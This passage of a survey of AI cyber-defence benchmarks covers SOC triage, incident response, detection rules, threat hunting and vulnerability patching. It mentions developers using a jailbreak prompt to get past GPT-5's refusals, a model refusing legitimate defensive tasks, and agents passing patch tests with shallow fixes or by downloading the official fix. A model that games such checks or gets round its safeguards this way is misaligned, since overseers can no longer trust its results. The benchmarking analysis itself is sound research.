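Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first only if its refusals are excluded. It refused every attempt at one machine, which a self-spreading malicious software package had infected, and Wang and colleagues averaged its results over the other nine. If refusals counted as failures, as they do in most benchmarks, Opus 4.7 would score about 71% for detection and 59% for planning, and would drop to seventh on the average of the two. Safeguards against misuse can therefore also hinder defenders. In SIABench, GPT-5 rejected some tasks until the benchmark's developers used a jailbreak prompt, wording meant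 to get past a model's safeguards.

### Stopping an intruder who is still active

Agents in SecRespond never carry out their plans, because they work from a read-only copy of a disk after the attack is over. They have no deadline, and there is no service that a hasty fix could break.

In March 2026, Cai and colleagues reported finding no benchmark of the whole incident response process. They argued that combining the existing single-task tests wouldn't fill the gap, because in a real incident each task depends on the others. SecRespond, which appeared four months later, combines investigation and planning, but on one machine at a time.

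Cai and colleagues propose SOC-bench, a benchmark based on the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline company. It has five tasks: noticing that a large attack is under way, examining the damaged files, working out what data the attackers stole, identifying the attackers and their methods, and recommending how to contain the damage. SOC-bench is still a design, and they haven't scored any models on it.

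The containment task divides the attack into 30-minute stages. At each stage, the agent sees the evidence a SOC would have by then. It can recommend actions such as isolating a machine or resetting a password, or explain why waiting is better. It earns up to 20 points for the actions, 40 for naming the right machines and accounts, and 40 for its reasoning, and loses 20 in each category for a bad answer. A correct recommendation that arrives a stage late would therefore lose points, but one that takes 29 minutes would score the same as one that takes two.

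The design has other limits. Its data follow the historical attack, so a good decision at one stage apparently wouldn't stop the intruder at the next. The five tasks don't include recovery, although Cai and colleagues list it as part of incident response. The Colonial Pipeline attack is also famous, so a model could recognise it and recommend the right actions from memory. This is hard to avoid because Cai and colleagues insist on using a real past attack for realism.

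No published score on any of these benchmarks measures containment or recovery under time pressure. The closest substitutes are contests. The attack-and-defence contests that Sanz-Gómez and colleagues ran put the defender under pressure, but they test only patching. Cai and colleagues also mention contests in which AI systems defend a network, but put them in a separate category because they usually differ from real operations.

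The missing tests matter because early decisions can be hard to undo. In *Bridging the First-Hour Gap*, a survey written for police officers, Sleeba C and Nath (2026) point out that switching off an infected computer can erase decryption keys held in its memory. Official advice on ransomware also conflicts, with some guides recommending an immediate shutdown and others recommending disconnecting the machine from the network first. A SOC has more expertise than a police patrol but faces the same choice. Sleeba C and Nath reviewed existing benchmarks and concluded that they don't capture what the first hour requires.

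### Which benchmarks have scores over time

Only three of the seven benchmarks have scores that let readers compare successive models, and only the ExCyTIn-Bench series has clearly grown since it was first published.

| Benchmark | Models scored | Scores over time |
|---|---|---|
| ALERT-BENCH | GPT-4.1 with all designs, five open-weight models with AIDA | No, one study only |
| SIABench | 11, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes, covering about 18 months of releases, and its developers promise to maintain a leaderboard |
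| ExCyTIn-Bench | 19, from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes, with newer models added after the first version |
| *CyberSOCEval* | Several at a time | No single series, only separate rounds by different developers |
| *SIR-Bench* | Amazon's agent only | No |
| SecRespond | 23, up to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 | Yes, for successive releases, all run in one study |
| SOC-bench | None | No |

None of the three series includes GPT-6 or any later model. They also use different scales, so they can't be combined into one trend line. SecRespond's results show that comparing a single pair of models isn't enough to measure progress. Kimi K2.6 did better than its predecessor at detection but worse at planning, while Claude Opus improved at both with each release.

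### Do the tests resemble a SOC's work?

SentinelLABS argues that benchmarks like these measure tasks, not workflows. It reviewed ExCyTIn-Bench, CyberSOCEval and two other sets of tests, and found that none measures how long a team takes to detect, contain or repair an intrusion. It also objects that a quiz assumes someone has already asked the right question and collected the right evidence, which is often the hardest part of an analyst's job.

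The complaint about time still holds almost entirely. ALERT-BENCH records how long an agent takes, and AIDA averaged 12.7 seconds per alert, but that is only the time to a triage decision. The complaint about ready-made questions is now weaker. In ALERT-BENCH the agent decides what to search for, and in SecRespond it has to find the problems on a disk without a list of questions.

SentinelLABS also argues that skill at mathematics and coding does little to improve performance on security work. It based this partly on an early version of ExCyTIn-Bench, in which the best score was 0.368. General-purpose models have since reached 0.606, which makes the claim look much less convincing, though some of those models may also have had security training.

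Its criticism of AI graders holds up better. It points out that a developer can tune a model to score well with a known grader, especially one from the same company. ALERT-BENCH avoids this problem because its labels come from the recorded attack. SecRespond relies on AI graders for every point, and its use of three graders from different companies reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. Testers have few cheap alternatives for grading open-ended reports, so Amazon's engineers settled for comparing words.

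SentinelOne sells security software and benefits from telling customers that model developers' scores aren't enough. But SOCs already use the measures it asks for, and a benchmark could include them. Testers would need a running network, an intruder who reacts to the defender, and a penalty for shutting down systems that the business needs. If every model started from the same point on the same network, testers could compare times to containment as easily as they now compare captured flags.

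## How well do AI agents write detection rules and hunt for intruders?

AI agents can now often turn a written description of an attack into a rule that works on recorded logs. They do much worse at hunting, where they must search raw logs without an alert or a question to start from. But the main hunting test dates from April 2026, so it includes none of the newest models.

### A perfect score for a bad rule

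A good detection rule fires on the attack its writer had in mind and on variants of it, but does not fire during ordinary work. A rule that fails in either way can still pass a test on a single recording.

Suppose the furniture retailer's intruder copies the customer records abroad with a program called quickcopy.exe. The retailer recorded 50,000 log events that night, four of which show the copying. One analyst's rule fires when a program called quickcopy.exe sends data. Another's fires when the customer server sends more than a gigabyte to an address it has never contacted. Both rules match the four events and nothing else.

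| | The recorded attack | The same attack with the program renamed | A month of nightly backups made with quickcopy.exe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on the program's name | Fires | Silent | About 30 false alarms |
| Rule on the transfer | Fires | Fires | One false alarm, on the first night |

Testers usually score a rule with F1, calculated from its precision (*P*) and its recall (*R*, the share of malicious events that the rule matches):

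F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Both rules have a precision and recall of 1 on the recording, so both get a perfect F1 of 1. To tell them apart, a tester would need to replay the attack with some details changed and run the rules on several weeks of ordinary logs. (The second rule has a weakness too, since an intruder could send the records in small pieces.)

Like a small triage test, a short recording can't show that a rule causes few enough false alarms. A rule that matches none of 50,000 harmless events could still cause 600 false alarms a day at a company whose machines produce ten million events daily.

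### From a threat report to a working rule

*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on the whole job of writing a detection rule. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells the security products Sentinel, Defender and Security Copilot. They took 37 public reports and detection references from Microsoft, Datadog, Palo Alto Networks and Splunk, and carried out the attacks they described on real Linux machines, on Microsoft's Azure cloud and on Azure's service for running containers (isolated packages of software). They recorded one to three days of telemetry from each log source, including harmless background activity.

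For each of 50 tasks, an agent gets a description of the behaviour to detect. One task is to write a rule that spots commands passed to *at*, a Linux program that runs commands later, because intruders use it to keep their access to a system. The agent can read the threat reports, search the logs and look up existing rules. It submits a rule in Sigma, a format that many security products can import, and a working query in KQL, Microsoft's query language.

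| Stage | Share of the score | How Chakraborty and colleagues grade it |
|---|---|---|
| Find the relevant threat report | 12.5% | AI judge |
| Name the attack techniques | 7.5% | Overlap with the answer key |
| Choose the right log tables | 10% | Overlap with the answer key |
| Run at least two successful queries | 5% | Yes or no |
| Submit the final rule and query | 65% | F1 for the query, AI judge for the Sigma rule |

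Chakraborty and colleagues tested ten models in 16 configurations, running some models at several levels of reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best total score, 0.637 out of 1. The results below for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are from medium effort, where each did best.

| Model | Total | Points for the first four stages (maximum 0.35) | Points for the final rule (maximum 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
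| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5 | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.572 | 0.226 | 0.346 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.513 | 0.244 | 0.269 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.225 |

The ranking changes if only the final rule counts. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 wrote equally good rules, so Opus 4.5's higher total comes entirely from the earlier stages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 would drop from third place to eighth among the 16 configurations. A SOC that wants rules would care mostly about the last column, while the stage scores are more useful for training a model, which is one of the uses Chakraborty and colleagues intend.

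Three successive releases in the GPT-5 family show no clear progress, since GPT-5.2 only matched GPT-5. But with 50 tasks, the margins of error are wide. GPT-5's 95% interval runs from 0.504 to 0.640, which includes the top score.

Agents averaged 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on the container service and 0.282 on the wider cloud. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that cloud attacks are the hardest to detect because an agent must connect events across several logs. But all eight cloud tasks are multi-step attacks that the researchers rated hard, while many of the Linux tasks involve a single command. The lower cloud scores may therefore be due more to the length of the attacks than to the cloud.

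The F1 part of the grade has a weakness like the retailer's. The answer key for each task is a set of text patterns. In a task about clipboard theft, for example, a log row counts as a correct detection if a command shell started one of three named clipboard programs. A row would therefore count as correct even if an administrator had used one of those programs for innocent reasons, and as false if an intruder had used a fourth program. Agents also test their queries on the same logs that Chakraborty and colleagues use for grading. The score therefore measures whether an agent can write a rule that fits a known attack, but not whether the rule would catch a new variant. The AI judge considers whether a rule is specific enough for production use, but only by reading the rule.

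The scores are still more informative than some higher ones. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) credits an earlier system with producing rule candidates from threat reports at 92% precision and 98% recall. But Chakraborty and colleagues describe what appears to be the same 92% as the system's precision in extracting API calls (requests to a cloud service) from the reports, which is only the first step towards a rule that works on logs.

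Microsoft's *CTI-REALM* is open source, so other testers could add altered attacks and longer stretches of ordinary activity. They would probably also want logs from outside Azure, because all the current telemetry comes from Microsoft's systems.

### Rules for attacks from the internet

GreyNoise, which sells threat intelligence and lists of addresses to block, released its AI Cyber Index on 12 November 2026. The index's 145 problems cover three tasks: writing rules for network traffic, writing rules for malicious files, and working out from evidence what an attacker did. GreyNoise tests each rule or list of evidence against recorded data that it labelled itself. It publishes refusal rates, time and cost along with performance.

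Running the rules is a stricter check than having an AI judge read them. The labels also have a practical track record, since GreyNoise has watched attacks on internet-facing systems for eight years and says more than 100,000 defenders use its labelled data. But such data mostly show how attackers get in, so they would be of little help in testing a rule meant to catch the retailer's intruder during the week it spent logging in to a dozen internal machines. If the recordings come only from GreyNoise's own sensors, they may also contain very little of the ordinary business traffic that sets off false alarms.

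The index is too small to rank 46 models finely. If the problems are split evenly across tasks, each task has about 48, and a score of 50% on one task has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The index can separate strong models from weak ones, but models ranked next to each other may differ only by chance.

### Hunting without a question

*Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) gives agents raw Windows event logs and requires them to report the exact times of malicious events. The researchers built the logs from recordings of 106 attack procedures, shifting the times and disguising the names. In each hunt, the agent uses database queries to search between 75,000 and 135,000 records without knowing how many malicious events there are.

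Claude Opus 4.6 did best of the five models in the April 2026 paper, flagging an average of 3.8% of the malicious events. No model found all of them in any run. To pass, a model had to reach at least 50% recall on every attack tactic. Tactics are the broad goals in MITRE's catalogue, such as stealing passwords or moving to other machines. Opus 4.6 reached 50% on 5 of 13 tactics, while GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.5 did not reach it on any.

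Kumar is co-founder and chief executive of Simbian, according to MSSP Alert's *New Simbian benchmark shows cyber defense limits of AI models*. Simbian sells a platform that automates security operations. It soon published results for 11 models, all of which failed. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* gives some of the scores. Each agent had a short threat briefing and 50 queries per hunt.

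| Model | Average recall per tactic | Share of malicious events flagged | Cost per hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46% | 4.49% | $17.98 |
| GPT-5 | 17% | 2.24% | $1.07 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Not given | 1.44% | $0.19 |

The first two columns differ by a factor of ten, probably because some attack steps leave far more events than others. Suppose an intruder guesses passwords, which leaves 1,000 events, and then creates an account, which leaves four. An agent that flags only those four has found 0.4% of the events but averages 50% across the two steps. Those four events could be very useful to a human analyst. The 46% therefore seems a fairer measure of how much of an attack Opus 4.6 noticed than the original paper's 3.8%, which makes the failure look worse than it is.

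Even so, 46% is low for a tool that works alone, and performance varied between tactics. Security Today reports that Opus 4.6 did best, at 63%, on resource development, in which attackers prepare things such as accounts and servers. The pass mark doesn't limit false alarms, so a model that flagged every event in the database would reach it.

Chona and colleagues derived their answer key from Sigma rules. This makes the key easy to produce and consistent, but the purpose of hunting is to find what the rules have missed. An agent that found a malicious event no Sigma rule covers would presumably get no credit. Running the same rules over the logs would score nearly perfectly without any AI. The benchmark is still a fair test of whether a model can recognise known attack behaviour in a large set of records without help, and in April 2026 the models mostly couldn't.

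### What a question gives away

Agents look much better when someone asks them specific questions. Cisco's Sec-ACE includes questions about Windows telemetry, and Antipov (2026) reports in *GPT-6 пошла в атаку, Claude заняла оборону* that the best models answered 64.3% of its threat-hunting questions correctly. Claude Opus 5.5 led the whole investigation family with 76.6%. GPT-5 scored 80.7% on SIABench's investigation questions but averaged 17% recall when hunting.

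A question narrows the search greatly. An agent asked "Which account logged in to the customer server at three in the morning?" can look for a login on that machine at that time, and one query may be enough. Without the question, the agent has to suspect the login first and, after finding it, decide whether to keep looking. Some models in Simbian's test stopped before using all 50 queries because they judged the task complete.

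These comparisons involve different logs, different scoring rules and, for Sec-ACE, newer models, so they can't show exactly how much the questions help. A cleaner experiment would run one model twice on the same logs, once with questions and once with a request to report whatever happened, and grade both runs on the same facts. ExCyTIn-Bench's logs and evidence graph already provide most of what this experiment needs.

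Even with the right records, judging how far an attack got is difficult. *SecLog-Bench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives models preselected evidence and has them classify only the attack's progress, as preparation, execution, result or not enough evidence. For example, a web request for a password file shows only that someone tried. If the machine's logs show the command running and the network traffic shows the file's contents going out, the attack has produced a result.

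The best of eight models chose correctly in 96 of 216 cases (44%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The test is hard and requires fine distinctions that an analyst might not always need to make. But an agent that can't tell an attempted attack from a successful one would give a response team poor advice, even with excellent search tools.

### Models, tools and prompts

Simbian attributes the failures to the lack of a better harness, one that gives the model information about the company's machines and users, fixed search procedures, and checks that make it keep testing its theories. Simbian sells such a product, so it benefits if buyers believe this. The explanation is still plausible, because a human hunter would know which accounts belong to administrators, and a harness could easily tell an agent to use its remaining queries. But the results don't prove it, since the models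 ran without that help. Running the same model on the same hunts with a commercial harness and a plain one would show how much the harness adds.

The choice of model also matters. With the same tools and query limit, Claude Opus 4.6 had nearly three times the average recall of GPT-5 and cost about 17 times as much.

In CTI-REALM, changing the model made more difference than removing tools. When Chakraborty and colleagues took away the threat reports, the scores of the five best configurations fell by 0.08 to 0.15. Part of this drop is automatic, because an agent without the reports loses the points for finding one, which were worth about 0.10 for Opus 4.6. The quality of the final rules fell by only 0.01 to 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. The task descriptions already specify what to detect, which may be why the reports added so little.

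Written advice helped a weaker model more. Chakraborty and colleagues gave GPT-5-Mini notes written by human experts, with a suggested workflow, query tips and rule templates. Its score rose from 0.371 to 0.432, closing a third of the gap to GPT-5. It got better at naming attack techniques but no better at running successful queries, which suggests that the notes supplied knowledge the model lacked but did not make it more persistent.

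Meng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-Assisted Blue Teaming via Standardized Threat Hunting*, argue more strongly for guidance. These university researchers built CyberTeam, a benchmark of 30 tasks drawn from 23 sources of information on threats and software flaws. A model either follows an ordinary prompt, such as an instruction to reason step by step, or works through a set sequence of modules that extract names, look up documents and summarise them. The table gives GPT-5.1's results on the five response tasks, with the best of four ordinary prompts for each task.

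| Task | Ordinary prompt | Guided modules |
|---|---|---|
| Recommending a response plan | 90.5 | 92.7 |
| Adjusting security settings | 86.9 | 91.0 |
| Writing a patch | 77.6 | 88.7 |
| Suggesting a patching tool | 91.4 | 98.2 |
| Finding relevant security advisories | 85.5 | 93.6 |

Guidance helped in every row, but part of the gain may come from added information rather than the method. In one example, GPT-5.1 gave generic advice about a ransomware group when given an ordinary prompt, while the guided version retrieved a government alert on the group and gave specific advice. Attaching the same alert to the ordinary prompt would make the comparison fairer.

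In the published scores, Llama 4 Scout is exactly 10.0 points below Llama 3.1 405B in all 25 combinations of response task and method, and Gemma 3 is exactly 0.9 points below Llama 4 Scout in 21 of them. Separate measurements with margins of error of a point or two would almost never differ by such constant amounts. The cause may be a mistake in preparing the table, and it may not affect the GPT-5.1 results, but other researchers should rerun the benchmark before anyone relies on the size of the gains.

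CyberTeam also uses "threat hunting" in a broad sense. Its models analyse written reports and database entries instead of searching live logs, so its high scores don't contradict Simbian's low ones. Meng and colleagues found that random typing errors in 10% of the reports' text lowered scores by less than 5%, but subtle changes of meaning lowered them much more, even with the guided modules.

There is some direct evidence that preparing live logs helps an AI defender. *BlueSTAR* (2026) tested two versions of a defender against the same intrusion, which began with a stolen foothold and ended with copied files. One version received the raw stream of events, which can reach hundreds per second. For the other, a program first grouped the events by the person or account responsible and listed the certificates and usernames the defender could act on. The researchers concluded that this extra step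 is essential for a usable AI defender. That conclusion is too strong, because they tested their own system on a single attack. But the reasoning fits Simbian's results, since an agent with 50 queries and 100,000 records has to do all of that grouping itself before it can start to hunt.

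## How well do AI agents repair and harden code?

By autumn 2026, the best AI agents could patch a program to stop a known attack more than nine times in ten, but stricter checks reject between a third and a half of those patches. Testers have often measured how well agents patch reported flaws, less often how well agents find and patch unreported ones, and have hardly measured secure refactoring.

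BountyBench, SEC-bench and Sec-ACE are only a few of the repair benchmarks. *PATCHEVAL* (Wei, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) lists 14 earlier ones, though at least three of these are collections of past flaws and fixes with no way to run the software.

### How testers grade a patch

Testers usually start with an exploit that works on the unpatched program. After an agent submits its patch, they rebuild the program and run the exploit again. Many also run the project's own tests to check whether the patch broke anything else. A security expert or an AI model may then read the patch and judge whether it removes the cause of the vulnerability.

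Suppose someone reports the flaw in the furniture retailer's search box and includes an attack that adds "OR 1=1" to the database command. An agent could reject every search that contains "1=1". The reported attack would fail and the shop's tests would pass, but the shop's code would still paste customers' text into its commands, so an attacker could type "OR 2=2" instead.

| Patch | Reported attack | Same attack with "2=2" | Search for "2-seater sofa" |
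|---|---|---|---|
| Reject searches containing "1=1" | Blocked | Succeeds | Works |
| Accept only letters and spaces | Blocked | Blocked | Rejected |
| Keep the customer's text separate from the command | Blocked | Blocked | Works |

The patch that accepts only letters and spaces protects the search box but annoys customers by rejecting legitimate searches. The shop's tests would catch this only if at least one included a search term with a digit or a hyphen.

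An expert would probably notice both mistakes. *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the current backlog of flaws. AI judges are cheaper, but Wei and colleagues found that they overlook syntax errors and often approve a patch because it looks like the official one. Most benchmarks therefore rely on checks that a program can run. A score means little unless the reader knows which checks the testers used.

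### One exploit or several

SEC-bench has one of the weaker checks, since the patched program only has to compile and withstand the exploit that the agent was given. When Lee and colleagues released the benchmark in 2025, the best agent patched 34.0% of the flaws. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol now passes 97.3% of the tasks for no more than $5 each, though the benchmark had grown from 200 tasks to 300. Its successor, *SEC-bench Pro* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026), has 344 flaws in browser engines and the Linux kernel, but it tests whether agents can trigger the flaws, not fix them.

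Shen and colleagues doubt that the 97.3% reflects real repair skill. In one of their examples, a wrong number in the compiler of mruby, a program that runs Ruby code, sometimes caused it to pass along a long list of values without packing it into the form that later code expected. That code then read memory it shouldn't have and crashed. The official fix corrects the compiler. The agent instead added a check where the program crashed, which stopped the reported exploit, but similar commands could still cause a crash and others silently gave wrong results.

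This seems to be common. SEC-bench has 92 tasks in which the official fix changes none of the functions listed in the crash report. In 64% of these tasks, the Codex agent changed one of the listed functions and passed. Shen and colleagues also found that about a quarter of agents' patches closely resembled the official fix, which they see as a sign of memorisation. Some of the resemblance may have another cause, since there are few ways to add a missing size check.

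PatchBench, a benchmark by Shen and colleagues, has 213 tasks. In each one, the fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report. To make memorised fixes less useful, Shen and colleagues moved old flaws into newer versions of the software and altered the surrounding code. They tested 11 agents. The top three stopped the original exploit in more than 97% of tasks, but their pass rates fell to 75–82% when their patches were tested against several exploits per flaw. Only about half of their patches also left the program behaving like a correctly patched copy on harmless inputs. Sixty-seven tasks were not solved by any agent, even with a larger budget.

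The 50% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws, because Shen and colleagues deliberately chose hard ones. Their comparison with a reference patch might also reject a reasonable fix that handles some unusual input differently. Still, the drop from 97% to about 80% is hard to dismiss, because it comes only from trying more exploits.

### The maintainers' own tests

When a project's maintainers fix a flaw, they often add tests that show how the repaired code should behave. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) used such tests to grade patches for 112 past flaws in 84 open-source projects. One flaw caused a function in the programming language PHP, which builds a list of numbers, to crash on certain mixtures of input. A patch that raises an error for every such mixture stops the crash and passes PHP's older tests. But PHP should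 accept a number written as text, and the maintainers' new test checks for this.

| Model | Known exploit stopped | Older tests passed | Maintainers' new tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% |

About a third of the Opus 4.7 patches that stopped the exploit failed the maintainers' tests. The older tests hardly distinguish between the models, so a benchmark gains little by adding only those to the exploit.

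Le and colleagues say that performance improved much more slowly on the maintainers' tests than on the exploits, but their figures don't clearly support this. From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the score on the maintainers' tests rose by 16.9 percentage points and the score on exploits by 12.5. Their claim holds only when progress is measured by the failure rate, which fell by more than half on the exploits and by less than a third on the maintainers' tests. With 112 flaws, the margin of error on the 60.7% is about nine points either way.

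The instructions and files an agent receives can matter as much as the model. Telling Sonnet 4.0 how to build and test each project raised its exploit score on C and C++ programs from 72% to 92%. On Go projects, showing it a readable exploit raised its exploit score from 69.4% to 95.2%, but raised its score on the maintainers' tests, a harder check, only from 41.9% to 48.4%.

Agents also sometimes find an existing fix. In one trial, an agent searched the web for the flaw, downloaded the official fix and followed it. Le and colleagues report that SEC-bench leaves a project's full history in the agent's workspace, where the agent can look up the later fix. Some of the 97.3% could come from this, unless Shen and colleagues removed the history before their test.

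These benchmarks mostly cover languages such as C, whose typical flaws involve memory. PATCHEVAL covers Python, JavaScript and Go, which are more common in web software like the retailer's shop. It checks fixes for 230 flaws with both an exploit and functional tests. The best system, the agent harness SWE-agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed only 53 of them (23.0%), although Wei and colleagues had told it which function was faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro without the harness fixed 52, at about a fiftieth of the cost. These results are out of date because they are for mid-2025 models. A rerun with current models would show whether web flaws are still harder for agents than memory flaws.

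### Attacking the patched program

In *P2Patch*, Iranmanesh, Moradi Sabet and colleagues (2026) check patches in a more demanding way, by attacking them. One agent writes an exploit for a known flaw and another patches the program. The attacking agent then looks for a different exploit that works despite the patch. The final patch must block every exploit it finds. In 41% of runs across 101 flaws in C, C++ and Java programs, the attacking agent got past a patch that had stopped the original exploit.

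Human programmers make the same mistake. The Java library plexus-utils unpacks archives, and an attacker could craft one that wrote files outside the destination folder. The official fix, from 2016, checked that each file's path began with the folder's path. But the path of a folder called "orders-old" begins with the path of a neighbouring folder called "orders", so an archive unpacked into "orders" could still write files to "orders-old". The maintainers closed this gap more than nine years later.

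An official fix is therefore an imperfect standard for grading. Iranmanesh and colleagues scored their patches separately on exploits that the official fix blocks and on exploits that get past it. Claude Code, working in a single pass, blocked 78.1% of the first group and 42.1% of the second, while P2Patch blocked 84.7% and 62.5%. The result supports Zhuo and colleagues' argument that defenders need agents that can attack. But the attacking agent has a limited budget, so it may miss some exploits.

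### Finding the flaw as well

The largest test of agents that must both find and patch flaws is the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. In the final in August 2025, systems from seven teams worked without human help for about 143 hours on open-source software in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the official results, and Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, later recounted the real flaws the teams had found.

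| | Found | Patched |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws, 2024 semifinal | 37% | 25% |
| Planted flaws, 2025 final | 54 of 63 (86%) | 43 of 63 (68%) |
| Real flaws in the final, official count | 18 | 11 |
| Real flaws in the final, later count | 25 | 12 |

Teams patched 68% of the 63 planted flaws and 80% of the planted flaws they found. DARPA's announcement incorrectly describes the 68% as a share of the flaws found. Both figures combine the results of all seven teams, so no single system did this well.

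The final also tested engineering as much as security skill. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, and the runner-up scored 219.4. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the score differences to stability, because several systems stalled or crashed partway through. One project needed about a terabyte of disk space.

After the contest, two simpler agents, Claude Code and a minimal patching program, also tried to fix the planted flaws, both using Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each received a working exploit, so it only had to write the patch. Experts rejected 20 of the 53 Claude Code patches that had passed every automatic check, and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches suppressed a crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. The two highest-scoring teams in the contest did better, with about 84% and 79% of their patches correct. The more accurate teams tended to test patches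 against several exploits, run the patched program on many random inputs, or have a model review the fix.

These are 2025 results from older models. Since then, researchers have mostly worked on making the finalists' systems usable elsewhere. *OSS-CRS* (2026) reports moving the winning system off the contest's infrastructure and using it to find 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) announced that the software behind this work was joining the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group under the Linux Foundation. Artificial Analysis's index now tests current models on finding and patching bugs together, but on a smaller scale than the contest and without its week of unattended running.

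### Still no test of refactoring

Wei and colleagues list no earlier benchmark that tests secure refactoring, and none of the 13 benchmarks that Le and colleagues surveyed does either. Both groups were looking for patching benchmarks, so a refactoring benchmark may exist under another name, but it would have to be obscure.

Researchers tend to build patching benchmarks in ways that exclude refactoring. Wei and colleagues cut each official fix down to the lines strictly necessary to remove the flaw and discarded any accompanying refactoring. That is sensible for grading patches. Refactoring is also harder to grade because much of it concerns code that nobody has attacked yet, so testers have no exploit that works before the change and fails after it.

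The most closely related benchmarks test whether agents write secure code. SusVibes, described in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025), takes projects that once had a flaw, removes the whole feature that contained it, and has an agent rebuild the feature. Tests then check whether the feature works and whether the old flaw has come back. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) reports that SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 61% of the 200 tasks, but only 10.5% of its solutions were secure. Current models may do much better. The task is also easier than refactoring in one way, because the agent doesn't have to preserve every quirk of existing code that other parts of the program rely on.

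The AI Cyber Challenge unintentionally came closer to testing refactoring. In shadowsocks, one large function had the same mistake in five places. Three teams patched instances that they had no exploit for, and some of their systems recognised the pattern and fixed all five together.

Suppose an agent converts each of the retailer's forty unsafe database commands correctly 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent. It would get all forty right in only 45% of attempts (0.98^40 ≈ 0.45). Real mistakes would probably cluster, which would raise that figure, but a high score on single patches still doesn't guarantee that an agent can finish a refactoring. Testers could measure this directly by planting the same mistake in dozens of places and attacking each one after the agent has tried to fix them.

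### From a patch to a protected system

A patch protects nobody until the people who run the software install it. If the retailer's flaw were in a library that its shop uses, the library's maintainers would first have to review the agent's patch and publish a new version. The retailer's programmers would then have to notice the new version, check that the shop works with it, and install it.

Google's security research team Project Zero found that vendors took 52 days on average to fix a flaw in 2021, according to Shen and colleagues. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge submitted patches in 45 minutes on average. If writing the patch took one week of those 52 days, an agent that fast would shorten the total only to about 45 days.

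SEC-bench, PATCHEVAL and PatchBench all stop after testing the patch on an isolated machine. *Benchmarking Automated Security Patch Backporting* (2026) covers one later step, adapting a fix to older versions of the software, which many organisations still run. The best tool, PortGPT, produced a working fix in 36 of 45 cases. The benchmark doesn't cover review or installation, which also come between writing a patch and protecting users.

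Reviewing patches may be the bottleneck. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a system that patched all 23 flaws it had exploits for, but cautions that this doesn't show whether maintainers would accept the patches. Kilian and Ingram, who work on software security at Google, point out in *From Finding to Fixing* (2026) that finding more flaws gives maintainers more work, and that security improves only once somebody has written a fix. Incorrect patches would add to that work too, because if a third of an agent's patches are wrong in ways that automatic checks miss, a careful maintainer has to read all of them.

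Researchers could measure this by sending agents' patches to projects that agree to take part and recording how many the maintainers accept, how long they spend on review, and how soon users install the new version. The Open Source Security Foundation would be a good place to try this, since Georgia Tech (2026) expects the OSS-CRS collaboration to strengthen ties with maintainers and make it easier to disclose and repair flaws.

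## What happens when the same models are tested on both attack and defence?

Models that are good at attack tend to be good at defence too, at least when they don't refuse either kind of task. But the studies that test both disagree about whether models are better at attack or defence. Even for a single model, the result can reverse with a different agent harness, a different account or a stricter definition of success.

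### Hacking puzzles and intrusion logs

Kassianik and colleagues made the most direct comparison of hacking puzzles with security operations centre (SOC) work by running Cybench's hacking challenges and the Boss of the SOC investigation in the same test harness. GPT-5.5 did best on attack and Claude Opus 4.8 did best on defence.

| Model | Cybench, share solved | Boss of the SOC, share of points |
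|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1% | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 86.4% | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 86.3% | 87.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.2% | 93.9% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 71.8% | 73.0% |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 40.2% | 62.1% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 25.6% | 38.4% |

Both tests are small, so the margins of error are wide. Opus 4.8 led GPT-5.5 by 12.8 points on defence, with a 95% interval from 0.9 to 27.4. The order at the top also depends on the scoring rule. Boss of the SOC deducts points for hints, and under that rule Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by 93.9% to 91.4%. When only final answers are counted, Sol led by 97.8% to 96.8%.

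Models that score well on one test mostly score well on the other. Among the seven Chinese models that Kassianik and colleagues added in late July, the published scores on the two tests have a correlation of about 0.92. This is unsurprising, since both tests require an agent to read unfamiliar files, run commands and recover from mistakes. The pattern is much less useful for comparing the strongest models, where GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 rank in opposite orders on the two tests.

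### What a bigger budget buys

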